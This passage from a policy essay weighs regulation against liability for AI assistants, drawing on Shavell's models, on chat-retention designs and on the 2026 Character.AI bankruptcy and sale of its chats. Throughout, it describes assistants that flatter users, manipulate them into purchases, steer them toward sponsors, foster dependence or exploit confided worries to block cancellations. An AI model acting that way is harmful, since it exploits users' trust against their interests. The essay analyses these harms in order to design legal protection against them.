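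| Separate safety log, deleted after 30 days | Missed, unless it shows in the last 30 days | No logs, unless the family asks in time | Can get only the last 30 days |
| Long storage for safety use only | Detectable | Logs available | Logs available by court order |
| Detection on the user's device | Detectable if the device keeps the history | Only what is on the device | Depends on the other user's device |
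| Copies held by the user | Missed, unless the user shares them | Available if the family can open them | Depends on the person threatening her |

A provider could run its safety checks on short-lived logs. According to the newspapers' motion, OpenAI already keeps ChatGPT's output in searchable 30-day tables before deleting or compressing it. A provider could run its crisis detector on a table like this, save only a dated flag for users it has referred for help, and delete the rest. It would then miss patterns that develop slowly and lose most of the evidence for later lawsuits. A court could also extend the 30 days, as Wang did for nearly all users. Legislators could limit such extensions by requiring courts to name particular accounts where possible. Kahn's order in the stalking case, for example, covered only one man's chats.

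A purpose restriction could let the provider keep a long history for detecting danger but not for advertising or training. If the woman in the loan example wrote that she was desperate, the provider could check whether her messages were becoming more despairing without passing anything to its ad system. OpenAI's locked store of preserved chats suggests that a company can separate data in this way. But thieves, staff and courts could still get access to the data, and a broad definition of safety could allow the uses the rule was meant to stop.

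A small program on the user's phone could look for signs of a crisis and display a helpline without notifying the provider. It could send the referral count California requires without identifying who was referred. The phone could also store the user's date of birth and share with the assistant only that the user is under 18. But the provider could not correct the detector's mistakes or intervene, and users could switch the program off. If the program detected a threat to someone else, it could warn that person only by reporting the user. The provider would still receive the conversation unless the main model also ran on the phone.

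The provider could delete each chat soon after answering and leave the only full copy with the user. The provider could also keep a short code computed from the text, which would no longer match if anyone changed a word before a trial. An injured user could then prove what the assistant had said. But the provider would have no chat history to check for signs of danger, and if a child died, the parents might be unable to unlock the phone that held the chats. This design works worst when the user is the threat, because he could delete the evidence.

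A provider could combine these designs by keeping a 30-day log for safety use only, holding the referral flags somewhat longer, and giving users verifiable copies of their own chats. That should be enough for the detection duties in California and Connecticut, and it would leave many families with evidence. It would still not help a stalking victim who came forward after the log had been deleted.

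## When does a rule in advance work better than a lawsuit afterwards?

A rule in advance usually works better when a company could cause harm without paying for it, either because nobody would sue or because the company couldn't afford the damages. Lawsuits work better when the company understands the danger far better than a regulator could and the people it hurts have good reason to sue. One assistant can cause both sorts of harm, since its memory might feed one user's delusion and also help sell things to millions of others.

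### Shavell's four considerations

The economist Steven Shavell compared regulation with liability in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983). Under regulation, an authority decides in advance which precautions a company must take. Under liability, the company chooses its own precautions but must pay for any harm it causes, which gives it a reason to be careful. Shavell argued that the better choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and how much each system costs to run.

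Liability leaves decisions to the company, which is usually an advantage because the company tends to know its own product best. The maker of an assistant has the chat logs and can test the same model with memory on and off. But companies don't always know more. OpenAI had no evidence on whether memory made ChatGPT more flattering across its user base, and a regulator who can compare several companies' assistants might notice a pattern that none of the companies has seen.

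A company's ability to pay matters because a lawsuit can't take more than the company has. If a start-up with $10 million causes $100 million of harm, the last $90 million costs it nothing. Insurance only partly solves this. *The judgment proof problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone who might owe $100,000 but could pay only $30,000. If he bought full insurance, 70% of the premium would cover the $70,000 he would never have had to pay himself, so he may sensibly buy less cover or none. An insured company may also take less care if its insurer can't see what it does. To price an assistant's risk properly, an insurer would need to see the company's tests and probably some of the assistant's chats.

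Many harms never lead to a lawsuit. Shavell's examples are health and environmental damage, which can be spread thinly over many people or hard to trace to its source. Manipulation by an assistant can have both problems. Embarrassment can also deter people from suing over intimate conversations, since a lawsuit may make those conversations public. One mother who sued over her son's use of Character.AI stayed anonymous to protect her family until she testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025).

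Liability tends to cost less to administer than regulation, because courts act only when someone has been hurt, while a regulator has to inspect careful companies too. *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (Shavell, 2012) develops this point. Individual lawsuits are expensive, however. Older American estimates put the cost of lawyers, courts and everyone's time at a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives.

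Shavell concluded that these considerations roughly explain existing law, which leaves ordinary accidents mostly to the courts and directly regulates serious hazards to health and the environment.

### Using both at once

In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell turned three of the considerations into a mathematical model, leaving out administrative cost. A company chooses how much to spend on care, and more care makes an accident less likely. Under liability alone, it tries to minimize

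cost of care + chance of an accident × chance of being sued × the lesser of harm and assets

A company that only faces lawsuits after an accident tries to minimize the cost of care plus the damages it expects to pay. Society would prefer it to minimize the cost of care plus the chance of an accident times the whole harm. The two goals coincide only if a lawsuit is certain and the company can pay in full. Otherwise, the company takes too little care.

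A regulator in the model knows how much harm companies cause on average but not how dangerous each one is, so it sets one standard for all of them. Safe companies then spend too much on care and dangerous ones too little. A 30-day retention limit would have this problem if it applied equally to a tax helper and a companion bot.

In the model, combining regulation with liability works best when lawsuits are fairly likely and companies can pay for much of the harm they cause. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would need without liability, because the threat of lawsuits pushes the most dangerous companies to exceed it. If lawsuits are unlikely enough or companies have few enough assets, regulation alone works just as well.

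In the model, every company obeys the standard, which makes regulation look better than it often is. Many data rules depend on fines, which have the same weaknesses as damages. The regulator may never detect the breach, the company may be unable to pay, or a court may annul the decision, as happened with Italy's fine over ChatGPT. Regulation avoids these problems only when an authority can control what a company does, for example by inspecting its systems or blocking the product until it complies.

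### One severe injury and five million small losses

Every number in this example is invented. An assistant with 50 million users causes one severe injury, for which a court would award $5 million. It also manipulates 5 million users into spending $30 each on things they would not otherwise have bought, which adds up to $150 million. The company's expected liability is

chance of a successful claim × the lesser of harm and assets

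The injured person has an obvious reason to hire a lawyer. If she has a 40% chance of winning $5 million, the company's expected payment is $2 million.

Hardly anyone would sue over $30. If one shopper in 100,000 sues and wins, 50 people collect a total of $1,500. The manipulated spending did 30 times as much harm as the injury, but the company pays less than a thousandth as much for it.

Class actions and state suits change this considerably. Suppose a class action has a 5% chance of recovering the whole $150 million, and the states have a separate 10% chance. If they can't both collect for the same losses, the company faces a 15% chance of repaying everything. The table compares a company with $10 billion to one with $25 million.

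| Claim | Harm | Chance of success | Expected payment with $10 billion | Expected payment with $25 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One severe injury | $5 million | 40% | $2 million | $2 million |
| Separate claims by shoppers | $30 each | 1 in 100,000 | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Class action | $150 million | 5% | $7.5 million | $1.25 million |
| State suits | $150 million | 10% | $15 million | $2.5 million |

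The larger company now expects to pay about $22.5 million for the manipulated spending. If it earned a 20% commission on that spending, it made $30 million, so the manipulation is still profitable. The smaller company expects to pay only about $3.75 million, or 2.5% of the harm.

Courts could make up for the low chance of success by awarding damages greater than the harm. With a 15% chance, the award would have to be about $1 billion, or $200 per shopper, for the expected payment to equal $150 million. That would deter the larger company but make no difference to the smaller one, which has no more money to pay.

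Fixed damages can also be too high. At the People-First Chatbot Bill's $5,000 per violation, five million claims would total $25 billion, more than even the larger company has. If the claims had a 5% chance of success, that company's expected payment would be $500 million, since it can't pay more than it has. That is over three times the harm, and the company might drop useful features to avoid the risk.

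A rule in advance has costs too. Suppose a ban on using stored chats to promote products requires $5 million a year in inspections, and each of the 50 million users loses 50 cents' worth of useful recommendations. The total is $30 million, so the ban is worthwhile if it prevents more than a fifth of the manipulated spending. That depends on how much of the manipulation relied on stored chats. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, removing memory would have eliminated 60% of one model's flattering answers and no detectable share of another's. Nobody seems to have measured the share for purchases, which a legislator would most need to know.

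If the ban's only benefit were to prevent $5 million injuries, it would have to prevent more than six a year.

### Four kinds of harm

Real cases don't come with probabilities attached, but Shavell's considerations still point in different directions for different harms.

| Harm | Who knows most about the risk | Can the company pay? | Will anyone sue? | Best main tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe individual injury | The company | Large companies can; start-ups may not | Often, if the family finds the chats | Liability, with a few basic safety rules |
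| Small losses across many users | The company, from its own tests | Usually | Rarely, without a class action or a state | A rule in advance |
| Commercial steering | The company and its advertisers | Usually | Rarely, because users don't notice | Purpose restriction and disclosure, with inspections |
| Emotional dependence | Nobody knows much | Varies | Rarely, before a crisis | Narrow design rules; liability for the worst results |

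Liability suits severe injuries because the danger of a reply depends so much on who receives it. Telling a user that he is right to trust his instincts may usually be harmless, but disastrous if he believes his neighbours are poisoning him. A regulator can't list such replies in advance, whereas a jury can read the whole conversation. But in Shavell's model, a death counts as a sum of money. It is therefore better to require cheap precautions that make sense for every company, such as referring suicidal users to a crisis line, than to rely on the threat of a lawsuit.

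A rule in advance can work better when each person's loss is small. For example, an assistant might talk people out of cancelling a $30 subscription by bringing up worries they confided months earlier. The company can run an experiment to measure how many cancellations this prevents, but each customer knows only that she changed her mind. Every company that sells subscriptions would gain from the practice in much the same way, so a single rule would fit reasonably well. A ban on using chat history in cancellation conversations would be short, and compliance would be easy to test with dummy accounts.

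Commercial steering may cost the user nothing. If an assistant recommends a sponsored hotel that is as good and as cheap as its rivals, the user has no loss to claim in court, even though she believed the advice was impartial. The hotel that lost the booking has more reason and more money to sue. American law lets companies sue over a competitor's false advertising, but a biased recommendation need not contain a false statement. Inspectors could look for steering in advertising contracts and in the data the recommendation system reads, so steering is one of the better targets for a purpose restriction.

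Neither advance rules nor lawsuits handle emotional dependence well. Character.AI's customers typically spend two hours a day on the service, according to a court filing that Smalley (2026) describes in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*. The company can measure those hours, but it can't easily tell whether they are a hobby or a retreat from all human company. Regulators and users can't easily tell either, since many people in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment preferred the flattering assistant that left its users less satisfied with their social lives. Legislators can still ban a few practices that are hard to defend. Connecticut, for example, barred AI companions from acting hurt when a minor wants to leave.

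### Character.AI in bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it deals with its debts or sells its assets. By then, according to Smalley, at least seven families had sued the company over suicides or mental-health harm. Some, including the mother of Sewell Setzer III, had settled. The company also faced government actions, including a suit by Kentucky.

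Smalley writes that the families' suits hastened the company's financial decline, but the public evidence doesn't show how much they contributed. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) links to its earlier report that the company cited high costs and potential litigation. The company was considering a sale in 2025, when PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* described talks with possible buyers and bankers. It then projected $50 million in annual revenue and had operating costs of millions of dollars a month, according to *Character.AI Weighs Sale or New Funding Amid Legal and Cost Pressures*.

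Lawsuits may also have reduced Character.AI's income indirectly. In October 2025, after several families had sued, the company announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). But regulators were also pressing the company, and the timing doesn't prove that the suits caused the change. If they did, liability made the company more careful despite its limited money, as Shavell's model would predict.

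### What injured users could collect

Character.ai's bankruptcy is a clearer test of whether a company can pay. On December 2, the company announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won the app, the brand and the AI models at auction with a bid worth over $32 million, and that Disney had won a licence to some of the company's intellectual property for $20 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The larger bid included $24.7 million in cash, as The News International reported in *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

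Together with Disney's payment, that comes to $44.7 million. Seven awards of $6 million, the amount the Los Angeles jury ordered Meta and YouTube to pay one user, would take $42 million of it. At the $2,000 per violation that Kentucky seeks, about 22,000 violations would use up all of it. The money would come to about $2 for each of the company's US accounts. The total leaves out any insurance and other assets, but it also doesn't subtract the company's other debts or the cost of the bankruptcy.

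Bankruptcy law makes collecting even harder. A filing automatically pauses most private lawsuits against the company. States can usually keep enforcing consumer-protection and safety laws, but they can't simply collect the money they win. People with injury claims normally rank behind lenders whose loans are secured by the company's assets.

The buyer may not owe anything to people with claims against the company either. According to the court-approved notice in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, as far as the law allows. Claims then generally attach to the money from the sale, and the product continues under a new owner.

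Victims can collect more if a richer company shares responsibility. Google, for example, was a defendant in the *Garcia* case and joined the settlement. A rule could require a start-up without such a partner to carry insurance, so that victims could collect from the insurer.

### What happened to the chats

The sale also tested how well data rules work when a company runs out of money. The assets for sale included chat histories from more than 21 million US accounts, more than 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the Oregon attorney general's office (Duncan, *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*, 2026). California's attorney general said the data linked each chat to a user's profile and included the risk scores that the company had given to users it flagged (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Chat Sale*, 2026). Records that a company creates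 to protect vulnerable people can end up in an auction.

Under American bankruptcy law, a court must appoint a consumer privacy ombudsman before approving a sale of personal data that breaks the company's privacy policy. This applies if the policy forbids transferring such data and is in force when the company files for bankruptcy. The ombudsman advises the judge on the risks to users and on possible conditions for the sale, but has no veto.

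This safeguard depends heavily on what the company wrote in its policy. Character.AI told users in its policy that "we do not sell personal information", according to the states, but the policy also allowed a transfer if the company was sold. The US Trustee, a Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, called the policy ambiguous. The Trustee pointed out that the company had updated the policy on July 1, while already looking for a buyer, and wanted the company to produce the earlier versions. Meanwhile, the chatbot was telling users who asked that it would share nothing without their permission.

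On October 30, Judge Brendan Shannon encouraged the appointment of an ombudsman but did not require it, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The Trustee appointed one, Lucy Thomson, on November 18 (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*), less than two weeks before the auction.

The states had little success at first. In October, attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia gave notice that any sale would have to address child safety and privacy. In early November, Shannon was set to overrule their objections to the bidding rules (Rijo, *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules*, 2026), and he approved the rules on November 4. The standard contract for bidders then omitted all nine conditions the states had requested, according to Rijo's *Character.ai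 sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026).

In mid-November, the company chose Smirks and Pangs as the opening bidder for the app, at $10 million in cash plus some of the company's liabilities. The deal required a court order letting the chats move without further consent from users, and its privacy promises would end when the sale closed (Rijo, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, 2026). Smirks and Pangs had existed for one day when it was chosen, according to *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026). If the bidder's only assets are the ones it is buying, future victims could face the same problem as past ones.

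On November 20 the states asked Shannon to exclude certain sensitive data from the sale, along with any models trained on that data, citing the FTC's model deletion orders. By late November the coalition had grown to 41 states and the District of Columbia, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*.

The company's December announcement gave them part of what they wanted. It said the buyer would not receive under-18s' accounts or any associated data. This protects only the minors the company can identify, and Kentucky alleges that the company doesn't verify ages. The announcement also lists the AI models among the assets being sold, without a similar exception for models trained on minors' chats. Someone will have to keep the excluded chats safe for as long as families might need them as evidence. As of December 5, the court had not approved the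 sales and had scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8.

The company says that transferring adults' chats is not a sale to a data buyer, because the chats move with the platform so that people can keep using their accounts. That is reasonable, since many users would be upset to lose years of stories and conversations, but asking each of them to opt in to the transfer would let them decide. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who recommends at least an opt-in, told Smalley that a buyer would be bound by the old privacy policy until users consented to a change. Calli Schroeder of EPIC is more pessimistic. In a remark quoted in EPIC's *AI Weekly*, she compared bankruptcy to a free escape from all of a company's privacy obligations. Who is right in this case will depend largely on Shannon's sale order.

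Most existing American data rules would not have prevented the problem. State privacy acts commonly exclude transfers in a merger or bankruptcy from their definition of a "sale", and the 10-year limit in the People-First bill is longer than Character.AI has existed. A 30-day retention limit on chats and everything derived from them would have left much less to auction, but only if it had applied years earlier. By the time a company is insolvent, its archive may be one of its few valuable assets, and its creditors have an interest in selling it.

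The case therefore supports Shavell's point about companies that can't pay, but it gives less support to current data rules. The Italian authority had fined the company €158,000 three months before the filing, but the fine did nothing about American users' chats. Only orders about conduct could still make a difference in December, because a court can impose them however little money a company has left. A court could, for example, exclude data from the sale or make the buyer keep the old promises.

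### Duties of loyalty

Some legal scholars want to combine the two approaches by making companies owe their users loyalty, as a lawyer does to a client. The best-known version of this argument is Jack Balkin's *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016). A fiduciary must act for another person because that person has to trust them. Balkin argued that online companies that invite people's trust and collect their data should have similar but weaker duties. They could still make money from advertising, but they could not win users' trust and then use their information against them.

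Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog went further in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021). Under their proposal, a company could not process data or design its product in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust it. The duty would cover the records an assistant keeps and the way it treats the user.

In the loan example, a loyal assistant could remember the woman's separation and warn her that she may have to make the repayments on one income, but it could not use the separation to choose the evening when she is most likely to accept a loan. Data minimization would be hard to apply here because the information is useful for both purposes. A duty of loyalty distinguishes the two uses by whose interests they serve. The duty would also apply if she had mentioned the separation only a minute earlier, when a retention limit would be irrelevant.

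A duty of loyalty has two advantages in Shavell's terms. It uses the company's better knowledge, because the law sets a goal and the company decides how a tax helper or a companion bot should meet it. It can also make claims easier to prove. A disloyal trustee traditionally has to hand over any profit from the breach, even if the beneficiary lost nothing. A similar remedy would suit commercial steering, where the user often can't show a loss.

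But taking away the profit isn't enough to deter a company that will probably not be caught. In the invented example, the company earned $30 million in commission. If the chance of a successful claim stayed at 15%, it would expect to give back $4.5 million. If easier proof raised the chance to 50%, it would still expect to keep half. Legislators would need to add penalties or give a regulator the power to inspect the company's systems before anyone complains.

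The Data Care Act, a federal bill that Senator Brian Schatz first introduced in 2018, shows how hard the duty is to put into words. It would forbid a provider to use people's data for its own benefit and to their detriment if the use results in foreseeable and material physical or financial harm, or would be unexpected and highly offensive to a reasonable user. If an assistant manipulated someone into a $30 purchase, the harm might not be "material", so a regulator would probably have to show that the use was highly offensive. The bill's duty also covers only the use of data, so it would not apply to an assistant that manipulates people through its manner alone.

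Richards and Hartzog's broader duty would cover that assistant, but it would also create more uncertainty, because someone has to decide what a user's best interests are. A lonely man who enjoys two hours a day with a companion bot may think it serves him well, and his sister may disagree. American courts might also find the duty too vague, as the Ninth Circuit did with parts of California's Design Code. Balkin answers free-speech objections by arguing that the state already limits what doctors and lawyers may do with their clients' secrets, because those conversations take place within a relationship of trust. This argument would help a state more in defending a limit on using chats to sell loans than in defending a rule against flattery.

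Lina Khan and David Pozen raised a more basic objection in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). A company that depends on advertising earns more when people stay online and reveal more, whereas a doctor doesn't normally earn more when a patient stays ill. The company's directors also owe duties to shareholders. Khan and Pozen doubted that a company could be loyal to both users and shareholders, and feared that a vague duty would distract legislators from changing the business model. Balkin replied that shareholders' interests never entitle a company to break the law, so a statute could put users first where the two conflict. That settles the legal conflict but leaves the financial incentive, which is stronger for an assistant that sells ads than for one that charges a subscription.

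Legislators could reduce the uncertainty by adding specific rules to the general duty. They might prohibit using chats about debt or illness to select ads, require companies to disclose sponsors, and bar assistants from pressuring users who are trying to leave. Companies and inspectors could check compliance with these rules in advance. The general duty would cover practices that legislators had not foreseen, and courts would judge those afterwards. This resembles the joint system in Shavell's model, in which a modest standard applies to everyone and liability pushes the riskiest companies to do more.

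A statutory duty would also survive a bankruptcy better than a privacy policy. Character.AI wrote its own promises and could revise them while it looked for a buyer. A duty on anyone who operates an assistant would bind the new owner from the first day of ownership, though it would not help users the old owner had already harmed.
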